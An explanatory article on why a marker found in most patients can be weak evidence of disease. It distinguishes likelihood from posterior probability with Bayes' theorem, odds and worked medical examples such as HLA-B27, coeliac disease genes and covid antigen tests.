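# Likelihood and Posterior Probability in Reasoning About Risk Factors: Why a Marker Found in Most Patients Can Be Weak Evidence of Disease

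## Two probabilities that sound alike

Medical researchers often arrive at figures such as "90% of patients with this disease carry the factor", because they can gather people who have a disease and count how many share a trait, an exposure or a test result. The figure then reaches people who know only that they have the trait, and who want to know whether they have the disease or will get it. They can conclude very little from the figure alone, because it is the share of patients who carry the factor, and they need to know what share of carriers have the disease.

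Both shares are conditional probabilities, or probabilities within a stated group. Statisticians write the group after a vertical bar, read as "given". P(factor | disease), the probability of the factor given the disease, is a likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. P(disease | factor) is a posterior probability, meaning the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Bayes' theorem connects the two, but they can differ greatly, which is easiest to see by counting people.

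### A population of 100,000

An imaginary population of 100,000 includes 100 people with a rare disease, and 90 of them carry the factor. One in ten of the 99,900 people without the disease also carry it, which is 9,990 people.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the factor | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
| Does not carry it | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

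In the "Disease" column, 90 of 100 people carry the factor, so P(factor | disease) is 90%. In the "Carries the factor" row, 90 of 10,080 people have the disease, so P(disease | factor) is about 0.9%, or one carrier in 112. Both fractions have the same 90 people in the numerator but different denominators.

A carrier's chance of disease depends on the number of healthy carriers, here 9,990, which the opening sentence doesn't give. As long as 90 of the 100 patients carry the factor, "90% of patients carry the factor" is true however many healthy people also carry it. If no healthy people did, every carrier would have the disease, and if 90 did, half of the carriers would. If all 99,900 healthy people carried the factor, a carrier's chance of disease would be about 0.09%, slightly below the 0.1% in the whole population.

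The same is true of real figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American deaths in 2000 as an example. Roughly 2.4 million Americans died that year, and about 1.36 million of them, or 57%, were 75 or older. But there were 16.6 million Americans in that age group, and 8.2% of them died. Probably nobody would tell a 75-year-old that the chance of dying within the year is 57%, because everyone knows plenty of old people who are alive. Most readers don't know of the healthy people who carry an unfamiliar gene variant or test positive on an unfamiliar blood test, so they can make the same mistake without noticing it.

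### The basic terms

A risk factor is a trait, exposure or finding that is more common among people who have or will get a disease than among others. The factor in the table qualifies because it occurs in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. A factor can meet this definition however few of its carriers fall ill, and it need not cause the disease.

The same factor becomes a marker when somebody uses it to judge whether a particular person has or will get the disease. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) distinguishes a "susceptibility/risk biomarker", which indicates the potential for developing a disease in someone without apparent illness, from a "diagnostic biomarker", which detects or confirms an existing disease. "Marker" here covers both because the arithmetic is the same. A person who has the marker is "positive"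 for it, whether or not a laboratory test is involved.

The remaining terms are all fractions from the table.

| Term | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the disease | Of everyone, the share with the disease | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Base rate of the factor | Of everyone, the share with the factor | 10,080 / 100,000 = about 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | Of people with the disease, the share with the marker | 90 / 100 = 90% |
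| Specificity | Of people without the disease, the share without the marker | 89,910 / 99,900 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Of people without the disease, the share with the marker | 9,990 / 99,900 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Of people with the marker, the share with the disease | 90 / 10,080 = about 0.9% |
| Negative predictive value | Of people without the marker, the share without the disease | 89,910 / 89,920 = about 99.99% |

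Sensitivity is P(factor | disease), and positive predictive value is the posterior probability stated as a population frequency. Specificity and the false positive rate add up to 100%, so each determines the other.

A base rate is how common something is in a given population, before considering evidence about any individual. For a disease that people already have, the usual medical term is prevalence. The population must be stated because base rates can differ between groups. The University of Texas' *Misunderstandings Involving Conditional Probabilities*, a teaching page on statistical mistakes, gives the example of HIV, which in most countries is more common among people who inject drugs than in the general population. A positive predictive value depends on the base rate, so it is also specific to the population it came from.

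The "false positive rate" is the share of healthy people who test positive. The term is easy to misread as the share of positive results that are false. In the table, the false positive rate is 10%, but about 99% of the positive results (9,990 of 10,080) are false.

The negative predictive value of 99.99% is high mainly because the disease is rare. A person who doesn't know their marker status already has a 99.9% chance of being free of the disease. Learning that they lack the marker cuts an already low risk about ninefold, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

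Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns of the table, and both predictive values come from the rows. *Biomedical nerdview*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objects to giving patients sensitivity and specificity. These measure how well a test sorts the sick from the healthy across a population, which is a public health matter. Patients with a test result want to know their own chance of having the condition, so they need the predictive value for that result.

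### The two meanings of "likelihood"

In ordinary English, likelihood means probability. In statistics it has a narrower meaning, and the difference matters here. The likelihood is the probability that a person with the disease has the marker, while the posterior probability is the probability that a person with the marker has the disease.

The technical sense of "likelihood" comes from the British statistician R. A. Fisher. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) defines the likelihood of a hypothetical value as proportional to the probability of getting the observed data if that value were the true one. For a factor that is either present or absent, the constant of proportionality can be set to one, so the likelihood of "this person has the disease" when the factor is present is P(factor | disease).

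*What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?* (Edwards, 1997) traces how Fisher came to give "likelihood" its technical meaning. In 1915 Fisher himself still used "most probable" and "most likely" as synonyms. Karl Pearson, then a leading figure in British statistics, and his collaborators mistook Fisher's method of estimation for an application of Bayes' theorem. Fisher replied in 1921 that people were using "probability" for two radically different concepts, and he defined "likelihood" to keep them apart. Edwards quotes the statistician C. A. B. Smith, who thought the choice of word perhaps "a little unfortunate" because "likelihood" and "probability" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. Edwards is inclined to agree; a word suggesting "support" might have served better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the term "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".

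A statistician using "likelihood" in Fisher's sense could correctly tell a carrier in the example that the likelihood of disease, given the factor, is 90%. Almost any carrier would take this to mean a 90% chance of being ill, but the actual chance is 0.9%.

People who work with likelihoods professionally still warn each other not to confuse them with posterior probabilities. In *What is the likelihood function*, a note for particle physicists, Cousins (2020) sees "great potential for confusion" in the term's overlap with everyday English. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) cautions that a value with a higher likelihood than another is not necessarily more likely. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, reports that students, teachers and researchers very often explain the likelihood as "how likely the parameters are", which is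 the posterior.

The posterior probabilities of "disease" and "no disease" must add up to 100%, because a carrier either has the disease or does not. The likelihoods need not, because each comes from a different group of people. A marker could be present in 90% of patients and also in 90% of everyone else, and it would then be worthless as evidence.

Medical writing mostly uses "likelihood" in its everyday sense, to mean how probable an event is. The FDA-NIH glossary, for instance, defines a prognostic biomarker as one that identifies the "likelihood" of a clinical event in patients. This usage is not wrong, but a reader who moves between clinical and statistical texts will find the same word used for the two quantities that most need separate names.

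### Phrases that leave out the denominator

Many common phrases about risk, such as "linked to", do not state which group the writer counted. "Linked to" would be true of the factor in the table, and equally true of one that 11% of patients and 10% of other people carry. The denominator in "found in most cases" is the cases, but a carrier reading the phrase is likely to be thinking about carriers.

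The phrase "90% accurate" is worse, because it can describe several different measures at once. In the example, the marker's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Overall accuracy is also 90%, since the test correctly classifies 90 patients with the marker and 89,910 healthy people without it, or 90,000 of 100,000 people. Yet fewer than one in a hundred people who test positive have the disease. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for a rare disease because declaring everyone healthy without testing anybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

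The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, has dealt with this problem in sales material for non-invasive prenatal testing, which checks whether a foetus is likely to have a genetic condition such as Down's syndrome. Three providers had advertised "detection rates" of 99%. The figures were accurate, but a detection rate is the test's sensitivity, the share of affected foetuses that it picks up. The ASA ruled against all three providers because it expected customers to read the number as the chance that their foetus had the condition after a positive result. The ASA's summary of the rulings, *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing (NIPT)*, gives figures for that chance, the positive predictive value, from a systematic review. They were 82% for Down's syndrome, 49% for Patau's syndrome and 37% for Edwards' syndrome, which means that most positive results for Edwards'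 syndrome were wrong.

One website, which the ASA saw in April 2019, stated that the test identified the three conditions "in over 99% of cases", without specifying which cases it meant. Its test supplier defended the claim partly by citing predictive values of 59% to 99%. The ASA did not accept these as sufficient, because they came from a study of women who already had a high chance of an affected pregnancy. Another provider's advertisement explicitly confused the two probabilities by stating that "a high risk result gives a risk of greater than 99%". That provider told the ASA that its test had a positive predictive value of 80.9%.

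The regulator objected that consumers would mistake the detection rate for the "likelihood" of the condition after a positive result. That is a fair description of the mistake if "likelihood" has its everyday meaning of probability. But in Fisher's terminology the detection rate is the likelihood, and the consumers' mistake is to treat it as the posterior probability.

### Two different errors

A person who answers 90% in the example may have made either of two errors. The inverse fallacy is giving P(evidence | hypothesis) when asked for P(hypothesis | evidence). Base-rate neglect is giving base rates too little weight, or none, when judging a posterior probability.

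People can also commit the inverse fallacy with the probability of a positive result in healthy people. Taylor, in *Getting the wrong end of the stick*, describes how the writer Leonard Mlodinow tested positive for HIV in 1989. The test gave a positive result for 1 in 1,000 uninfected blood samples, which his doctor took to mean that he had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being uninfected. But only about 1 in 10,000 people in his low-risk population were infected. Testing 10,000 of them would produce one true positive and about ten false positives, so the odds were about 10 to 1 against infection.

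Someone can neglect base rates without confusing the two conditional probabilities. They may see that the marker is present in 90% of patients and 10% of others, and weigh 90 against 10 as if the two groups were the same size. That gives 90 / (90 + 10), which is also 90%. The two errors give the same answer here only because the sensitivity and the false positive rate add up to 100%.

The inverse fallacy and ignoring the base rate can give different answers. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, works through a well-known breast-screening problem in which 1% of women have cancer, and mammograms are positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The correct posterior probability of cancer after a positive mammogram is 7.8%. The inverse fallacy gives 80%, and ignoring the base rate gives 80 / (80 + 9.6), or about 89%.

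## How two base rates turn a likelihood into a posterior

The 90 people in the example who have both the disease and the factor are 90% of the 100 patients and 0.89% of the 10,080 carriers. Either percentage, applied to its own group, has to give the same 90 people. Dividing the counts by the size of the population turns this into an equation between probabilities:

P(disease | factor) × P(factor) = P(factor | disease) × P(disease)

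Dividing both sides by P(factor) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | factor) = P(factor | disease) × P(disease) / P(factor)

With the figures from the example, the right-hand side is 0.90 × 0.001 / 0.1008, which is 0.0089, or 0.89%.

The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject appeared in the 1760s, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "mathematical triviality", and deriving it takes only one division. It is useful because researchers can usually measure the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis more easily than the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

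The posterior is the likelihood multiplied by the base rate of the disease and divided by the base rate of the factor. In the example, the factor is about 101 times as common as the disease, so the posterior is about 1/101 of the likelihood. For the American deaths in 2000, the ratio of all deaths to people aged 75 or older was 0.144, so the likelihood of 57% gives a posterior of 8.2%.

Warnings about base rates often mention only the disease's base rate. In his lecture notes *Statistical Inferences vs. Probabilistic Deductions*, Spanos (2019) says that people who confuse the two conditional probabilities are ignoring the ratio of the two base rates. Knowing that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that 90% of patients carry the factor is not enough to work out a carrier's risk. The posterior is 18% if 0.5% of the population carry the factor, but 0.18% if half the population carry it.

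### When the two probabilities are equal

The likelihood and the posterior are equal when the disease and the factor are equally common, because the ratio of base rates is then one. They are also equal if nobody has both the disease and the factor, since both probabilities are then zero. Otherwise, the posterior is lower than the likelihood when the factor is more common than the disease, and higher when the factor is rarer.

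Mihaescu, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2011) show both cases with a single disease in *Predictive genetic testing for the identification of high-risk groups*. They simulated 10,000 people, 30% of whom developed the disease. Each person's score was the number of risk variants they carried at 50 places in the genome. The researchers classed everyone at or above a chosen score as high-risk, and they could make this marker more or less common by changing the cutoff.

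In the version where the variants had the strongest effects, the high-risk group was first defined as the top 10% of scores. This group included only 28% of the people who developed the disease, but 98% of the group developed it. With a cut-off of 15 variants, which at least half of the population reached, the high-risk group included 97% of the people who developed the disease, but only 53% of the group developed it. The two percentages were equal when the high-risk group was 30% of the population, the same size as the group with the disease.

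### The ceiling on the posterior

The number of people with both the disease and the factor can't be larger than the number with the disease. In the example, at most 100 of the 10,080 carriers could be patients, so the posterior could not exceed 100/10,080, or 0.99%. In general:

P(disease | factor) ≤ P(disease) / P(factor)

The posterior reaches this ceiling only if every patient has the factor. Suppose the marker were present in all 100 patients instead of 90, with the same number of healthy carriers. There would then be 100 patients among 10,090 carriers, and the posterior would rise from 0.89% to 0.99%. (The ten additional carriers also raise the factor's base rate, but only from 10.08% to 10.09%.) A carrier's probability of disease therefore rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even though "found in every single patient" sounds much more alarming than "found in 90% of patients".

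The ceiling also follows from rearranging Bayes' theorem. If the factor is 8.9 times as common among patients as in the whole population, as in the example, then the disease must also be 8.9 times as common among carriers as in the whole population. When a tenth of the population carry the factor, this multiple can't exceed ten, because at ten every patient carries it. A carrier's probability of disease is therefore at most ten times the base rate, which is still small if the disease is very rare.

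The ceiling is useful when nobody has measured the sensitivity, because it requires only the two base rates. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and half the population have some trait, a person with the trait has at most a 0.2% chance of the disease, whatever share of patients have it. The ceiling can also show when a better marker would hardly help. In Mihaescu and colleagues' simulation, the high-risk group with the cut-off of 15 variants had a predictive value of 53%, close to its ceiling of about 55%. If the factor is rarer than the disease, the ratio of the disease's base rate to the factor's is above one, so the ceiling places no limit on the posterior.

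### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Researchers more often know how common a factor is among patients and among people without the disease than how common it is in the whole population. They can then calculate the factor's base rate by adding the shares of the population who carry it with and without the disease. Patients who carry the factor are 90% of 0.1% of the population, or 0.09%. Healthy carriers are 10% of 99.9%, or 9.99%. The total is 10.08%, nearly all of it from healthy people. For a rare disease, the factor's base rate is therefore almost equal to the false positive rate.

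The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. In the whole population, 100 people have the disease and 99,900 don't, so the odds are 1 to 999. Among carriers, 90 have it and 9,990 don't, so the odds are 1 to 111.

Looking only at carriers reduces the 100 patients to 90, which is multiplication by the sensitivity. It reduces the 99,900 healthy people to 9,990, which is multiplication by the false positive rate. The odds therefore change by a factor of 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. This number is the likelihood ratio, the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Calling the odds before the evidence the "prior odds" and the odds after it the "posterior odds", Bayes' theorem becomes:

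posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 111 mean one patient for every 111 healthy carriers, or one in 112 carriers, which is 0.89% again. The factor's base rate cancels out, but the information in it is still necessary and now comes in through the false positive rate.

Sensitivity by itself reveals little about a carrier's chance of disease. Suppose a different marker is present in only 9% of patients and 1% of healthy people. Its likelihood ratio is also 9. In the same population, 9 patients and 999 healthy people would have it, so a carrier's chance of disease would again be 0.89%. A newspaper could truthfully report that one marker is found in nearly all patients and the other is absent in nearly all patients, even though carriers of either have the same chance of disease.

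Breast screening gives similar numbers. In *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (*Significance*, 2025), the science writer and statistician Robert Matthews assumes that 0.5% of screened women have breast cancer, and that mammography is positive for 85% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8.5. A positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1:199 to about 1:23, a probability of roughly 4%. Matthews points out that screening is far from useless on these figures, since a positive result raises the odds almost ninefold. The probability remains low because so few of the women screened have cancer.

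### What it takes to pass 50%

A carrier is more likely than not to have the disease when the posterior odds are above 1. Setting prior odds times likelihood ratio greater than 1, and rearranging, gives a limit on the false positive rate:

false positive rate < sensitivity × P(disease) / (1 − P(disease))

In the example, a person with the marker is more likely than not to have the disease only if the marker's rate among people without the disease is below 0.90 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.09%. The actual rate is 10%. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio would have to be above 999, and it is 9. The limit is higher for more common diseases. With the same sensitivity, it is about 0.9% when 1% of people have the disease and 10% when 10% have it.

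Meng's *Double Your Variance, Dirtify Your Bayes, Devour Your Pufferfish* gives an equivalent condition that is easier to remember. A positive result is more likely right than wrong exactly when the test's overall error rate is lower than the base rate of the disease. This is because true positives must outnumber false positives, and adding the patients the test misses to both counts doesn't change which is larger. The first count then includes all the patients, and the second includes all the test's errors. In the example, there are 100 patients and 10,000 errors (10 missed patients and 9,990 false positives), so a positive result is more likely wrong than right.

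This also gives a quick way to interpret a claim such as "90% accurate". If a test gives the wrong result for 10% of the people who take it, most of its positive results can be correct only if more than 10% of those people have the disease.

The condition applies to any rare event, and the Significance article uses it to explain why seismologists have had so little success predicting earthquakes. Suppose a warning sign preceded every major earthquake. Its sensitivity would be 100%, but most alarms would still be false unless the false positive rate was below the odds of an earthquake, which for rare events are almost the same as the base rate. The chance of a major earthquake striking a given city in a given week is far below 1%, so the false positive rate would have to be just as low. Matthews argues that nothing known about how rock behaves under stress makes that plausible.

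### Changing one input at a time

The posterior depends on three inputs, some more than others. The first row of the table shows the original example, and each later row changes one input while keeping the population at 100,000.

| Change | Carriers with the disease | Carriers without it | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,990 | 9 | 0.89% |
| Sensitivity from 90% to 100% | 100 | 9,990 | 10 | 0.99% |
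| False positive rate from 10% to 1% | 90 | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Base rate of the disease from 0.1% to 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 50% |

A sensitivity of 90% can rise only to 100%, which would multiply the likelihood ratio by just 1.11. Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would multiply the ratio by ten, and cutting it further to 0.1% would multiply the ratio by ten again, bringing the posterior to 47%.

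Sensitivity does matter when it is low. Halving it to 45% would roughly halve the posterior, to 0.45%. Sensitivity also matters a great deal to people who test negative, because raising it to 100% would cut their risk from about 1 in 9,000 to zero. A highly sensitive marker can therefore be good at ruling out a disease even though a positive result is weak evidence of it.

When a test's sensitivity is high, its exact value has little effect on the posterior, so people can sometimes estimate the posterior closely without knowing the sensitivity. In 2015, Meng heard a puzzle about a rare disease on the American radio show *Car Talk*. The disease affected 0.1% of people, and the test was "95 percent accurate", which the host, Ray Magliozzi, explained as 5% of people testing positive without having the disease. He reasoned that 1,000 tests would produce 50 false positives and one true positive,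 so someone who tested positive had a 1 in 51 chance of having the disease, or just under 2%.

Meng noticed that the puzzle never stated what share of patients the test would detect. Magliozzi had in effect assumed that it would detect all of them. If it detected only 95%, the correct answer would be 1.87% instead of 1.96%, which would make no difference to a patient. Meng also proved that the shortcut of dividing the base rate by the sum of the base rate and the false positive rate gives an upper limit on the posterior, provided that the base rate is no higher than the share of patients the test misses. This condition nearly always holds for a rare disease. In the running example, the shortcut gives 0.99%, while the true value is 0.89%.

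German guidance on covid-19 self-tests contains a realistic example of the third row. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, published *Was ist bei Antigentests zur Eigenanwendung (Selbsttests) zum Nachweis von SARS-CoV-2* in its journal *Epidemiologisches Bulletin* in February 2021. The article assumes that 0.22% of the people testing themselves are infected and that the test detects 60% of them. With a false positive rate of 3%, about 4.2% of people who test positive are infected. With a false positive rate of 1%, 11.5% are. Detecting every infection while keeping the 3% rate would still leave the figure below 7%, so in this example cutting the false positive rate by two percentage points raises it more than increasing sensitivity by forty.

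### One test in two populations

Earlier guidance from the same institute has an example similar to the last row of the table. In *Testergebnisse richtig einordnen* ("Interpreting test results correctly"), Lein, Leuker and colleagues (2020) compared using rapid antigen tests for covid-19 in the general population and in people with symptoms. At the time, perhaps 5 in 10,000 people in the general population had the infection. Among people with symptoms, they assumed that 1,000 in 10,000 had it.

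For both groups they used a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. They treated 80% as the most a test could achieve in practice, since only about 80% of samples from infected people contain the virus at all, partly because of mistakes in taking the swab. Manufacturers advertised sensitivities of 90% to 98%, but had obtained these figures from samples in which a PCR laboratory test had already found the virus.

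| Per 10,000 people tested | General population | People with symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 5 | 1,000 |
| Infected and positive | 4 | 800 |
| Not infected but positive | 200 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.0% | 81.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.99% | 97.8% |

(The article prints the first predictive value as 1.9%, but 4/204 is closer to 2.0%.)

The likelihood ratio is 80% / 2%, or 40, in both columns. A positive result raises the odds of infection from 1:1,999 to about 1:50 in the general population, and from 1:9 to about 4.4:1 among people with symptoms. The number of false positives is nearly the same in the two groups, because most people in both are uninfected, but there are 200 times as many true positives among people with symptoms.

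The two columns also show how someone could confuse sensitivity with predictive value for years without noticing. Among people with symptoms, 10% have the infection and 9.8% test positive. Because these two base rates are almost equal, the predictive value of 81.6% is close to the sensitivity of 80%. A doctor who saw only such patients, and who believed that a test with 80% sensitivity is right about 80% of positive results, would find this confirmed by experience. In mass testing, the same belief would overstate the predictive value by a factor of about 40.

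Lein and colleagues concluded that people with a positive rapid test should have a PCR test to confirm it. Their comparison uses the simplifying assumption that the rapid test performs equally well in both groups, although sensitivity can change from one population to another. A difference in sensitivity could not explain the gap between 2.0% and 81.6%. Even if the test had detected all five infections in the general population, the predictive value there would have been only 2.4%.

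### When a high likelihood gives a low posterior

A marker present in most patients gives a low posterior whenever it is much more common than the disease in the population being considered. If the marker is 20 times as common as the disease, the posterior is one twentieth of the likelihood, so it is at most 5% even if every patient has the marker. If the marker is 1,000 times as common, the posterior is at most 0.1%.

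The rule can also be stated in terms of healthy people, which is more convenient when the evidence comes from comparing them with patients. The posterior is below 10% if the false positive rate is more than nine times the product of the sensitivity and the prior odds. For a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a marker with 90% sensitivity, that threshold is about 0.8%. So if 90% of patients and 1% of healthy people have the marker, a person who has it has less than a 10% chance of having the disease.

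In *Epidemiologic evaluation of screening for risk factors*, Khoury, Newill and Chase (1985) calculated how the relative frequencies of a genetic marker and a disease affect screening. They found that these frequencies affect both sensitivity and predictive value even when carriers have a very much higher risk than non-carriers. Lowering the score that counts as positive can reduce the posterior probability of disease among people who test positive. It catches patients whom the marker used to miss, but it usually adds healthy people too, and when the disease is rare there are far more of them to add.

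## Markers that nearly all patients carry

When a marker is more common than the disease, a stronger link between the two raises sensitivity but leaves the positive predictive value low, as Khoury and colleagues also found. Four well-studied markers fit this pattern to different degrees: the inherited gene variants HLA-B27 and HLA-DQ2/DQ8, past Epstein-Barr virus infection, and smoking.

| Marker and disease | Patients who have the marker | Everyone who has the marker | Base rate of the disease | People with the marker who have or get the disease |
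|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA-B27, ankylosing spondylitis | 85% | 8% | 0.1–0.7% | 1–7% |
| HLA-DQ2/DQ8, coeliac disease | 99.7% | 56% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Epstein-Barr virus, multiple sclerosis | 99.9% | 95% | 0.3% (lifetime) | 0.32% |
| Smoking at any time, lung cancer (Swiss men) | 90% | 57% | 6.7% (lifetime) | 11% |

### HLA-B27 and ankylosing spondylitis

Ankylosing spondylitis is a chronic inflammation of the spine and the joints that connect it to the pelvis. HLA-B27 is a variant of a gene whose protein displays fragments of microbes to immune cells. *Fifty years after the discovery of the association of HLA B27* (Braun and Sieper, 2023) reports that about 85% of patients carry the variant, compared with about 8% of people in central Europe, and describes this as the strongest known association between a common gene variant and a human disease.

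A random carrier's risk also depends on how common the disease is. *Multi-omic insights from a multi-ancestry genome-wide meta-analysis of ankylosing spondylitis*, a genetic study from 2025, puts the prevalence at 0.1% to 0.7% in most populations. At 0.1%, a group of 100,000 central Europeans would include 100 patients. Of those patients, 85 would be among the 8,000 carriers, so a carrier's chance of having the disease would be 1.1%. At 0.7%, 595 of the 8,000 carriers would have the disease, a chance of 7.4%.

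Published estimates of the share of carriers who develop the disease cover about the same range. Braun and Sieper give 1–2%, the genetic study gives 1–5%, and *Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis*, a 2026 review, gives 5–8%. Direct counts are too small to settle the matter. In 1975, researchers examined 78 blood donors with HLA-B27 and diagnosed the disease in 20% of them. A later Dutch study of almost 3,000 people aged 45 or older found it in 1.3% of carriers, which is only about three people, since a sample of that size has about 230 carriers. Even at the highest current estimate, more than nine in ten carriers don't develop the disease.

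A patient with chronic back pain starts from a higher probability. Doctors now usually look for axial spondyloarthritis, a broader diagnosis that also includes patients whose X-rays don't yet show definite joint damage. *Diagnosis, monitoring, and management of axial spondyloarthritis* gives such a patient a 5% starting probability of having it. The marker is somewhat less sensitive for this diagnosis, since up to 30% of patients with axial spondyloarthritis lack the marker, according to *How to translate genetic findings into clinical applications in spondyloarthritis?* (2024).

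Of 1,000 people with chronic back pain, 50 would have the disease, and at least 35 of them would carry HLA-B27. If the other 950 carry it at the general rate of 8%, they add 76 carriers. A carrier's probability of disease is therefore 35 out of 111, or about 32%. It would be 36% if the sensitivity were 85% instead of 70%. A back pain patient who tests negative has a probability of only 1–2%. The likelihood ratio is about 9 to 11 both in the general population and among back pain patients, but the probability of disease after a positive result is a few percent for a random carrier and about one in three for a carrier with chronic back pain.

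Doctors can raise the starting probability further before they order the test. *Perspectives on the Genetic Associations of Ankylosing Spondylitis* lists seven features to ask about, including pain that began before age 40, pain that improves with gentle exercise, and an affected parent, sibling or child. If a patient has four or more of these, a positive HLA-B27 result may raise the probability above 90%. With a likelihood ratio of about 10, the result can do this only if the answers have already brought the probability to around half. Reaching 95% would require a starting probability of about two thirds.

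This explains how medical opinion on the HLA-B27 test could vary so much. Braun and Sieper quote a 1980 expert review that concluded that knowing a patient's HLA-B27 status "seems to provide only minimal help to the physician". Two years later, another review used graphs derived from Bayes' theorem to show that the test was useless for screening healthy people but helpful in certain patients. *A guideline on biomarkers in the diagnosis and evaluation in axial spondyloarthritis* (2024) strongly recommends the test for people whose back pain began before the age of 45 and has lasted over three months.

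The strength of HLA-B27 as evidence also varies between populations. The 2026 review reports that about 2% of African Americans carry the marker, and that only about 48% of African American patients with ankylosing spondylitis do. A negative result is therefore a poor way to rule out the disease in this group, as the review notes. But a positive result is stronger evidence than it is in Europeans, even though a smaller share of patients carry the marker, because the likelihood ratio is 48/2, or 24, compared with 85/8, or about 11. From a starting probability of 5%, a positive result would raise the probability of disease to 56%.

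### HLA-DQ2/DQ8 and coeliac disease

In coeliac disease, the immune system reacts to gluten and damages the small intestine. The reaction depends on proteins that hold fragments of gluten where immune cells can recognise them. Nearly all patients carry gene variants for at least one of three such proteins, HLA-DQ2.5, HLA-DQ8 and HLA-DQ2.2.

Anderson, Henry and colleagues (2013), in *A novel serogenetic approach determines the community prevalence of celiac disease*, looked for these variants in 356 Australians whose biopsies had supposedly confirmed coeliac disease. All but five had at least one. Doctors re-examined four of the five and concluded that they did not have the disease. The fifth declined to be re-examined. Excluding those four, 351 of 352 patients (99.7%) had a variant. In random samples of adults from the same part of Australia, 56% had one.

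The researchers also used the genes to estimate how common the disease was. Of the women in the community sample with complete data, 48 had tested positive for an antibody typical of coeliac disease. If all 48 had the disease, nearly all of them would carry one of the variants. If none had it, about 27 would carry one, the same proportion as in the general population. In fact 34 did, so the researchers estimated that about 14 of the women had coeliac disease. This gives a prevalence of about 1.3%, with a wide confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.7%. The estimate for men was also 1.3%, and other antibody tests gave estimates of up to 1.9%.

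With a prevalence of 1.3%, a population of 100,000 would look like this:

| | Coeliac disease | No coeliac disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a variant | 1,296 | 54,704 | 56,000 |
| Has none | 4 | 43,996 | 44,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 98,700 | 100,000 |

P(factor | disease) is 99.7%, but P(disease | factor) is 1,296 out of 56,000, or 2.3%. Learning that they have one of the variants raises a person's chance of coeliac disease from 1.3% to 2.3%. Even perfect sensitivity would leave this figure at about 2.3%, because the marker is so common. At the higher prevalence of 1.9%, the figure would be 3.4%.

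Some doctors have nevertheless diagnosed the disease from the genes. *Pitfalls in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease and Gluten-Related Disorders* reports false diagnoses made this way. It also reports that doctors have seldom missed a real case because they misinterpreted the rarer variants.

### What a negative result can rule out

A negative result is far more informative. Only 4 of the 44,000 people without a variant have coeliac disease, so the negative predictive value is 99.99%. A negative result therefore lowers a person's estimated risk from 1 in 77 to about 1 in 11,000.

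A negative result can be strong evidence against disease when hardly any patients lack the marker. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is the share of patients who lack the marker divided by the share of healthy people who lack it. Here that is 0.3% divided by 44.6%, or about 1/150. A negative result multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio, just as a positive result multiplies them by the ordinary likelihood ratio.

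The negative predictive value is a less reliable guide, because it is high even for a useless test when the disease is rare. If people tossed a coin and counted tails as a negative result, 98.7% of those who got tails would be free of coeliac disease, the same as in the whole population. A negative predictive value "above 99%" is therefore only slightly better than chance.

The difference matters because studies disagree about how strongly a negative gene test counts against coeliac disease. *Relevance of HLA-DQB1\*02 Allele in the Genetic Predisposition of Children*, a meta-analysis, gives a pooled likelihood ratio of 0.19 for a negative result, which reduces the odds of disease only to about a fifth. The table compares this with the Australian figure and the coin, for a random person and for a patient whose doctor puts the chance of coeliac disease at 50%.

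| Test | Negative predictive value at 1.3% prevalence | Negative predictive value when the starting probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 98.7% | 50% |
| Gene test, pooled figure | 99.8% | 84% |
| Gene test, Australian figure | 99.99% | 99.3% |

All three tests look excellent in the general population. For a patient already suspected of having the disease, the chance of disease after a negative result is 16% using the pooled figure and less than 1% using the Australian figure.

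The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of a positive test. The meta-analysis counted only the complete DQ2 and DQ8 types, whereas Anderson and colleagues also counted DQ2.2. Without DQ2.2, 344 of their 352 patients would have tested positive, along with about 40% of the population. The risk after a positive result would have been slightly higher, at 3.2%, but a negative result would have cut the odds only about 27-fold. That reduction is still much larger than the pooled figure, so the definition can't fully explain the disagreement.

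The re-examined patients also affect how much a negative result means. If Anderson and colleagues had accepted all five exceptions as genuine, sensitivity would have been 98.6% instead of 99.7%. A positive result would have meant almost the same, but a negative one would have cut the odds of disease about 32-fold instead of 150-fold. So few patients lack the marker that a few wrong diagnoses among them can change the strength of a negative result several times over.

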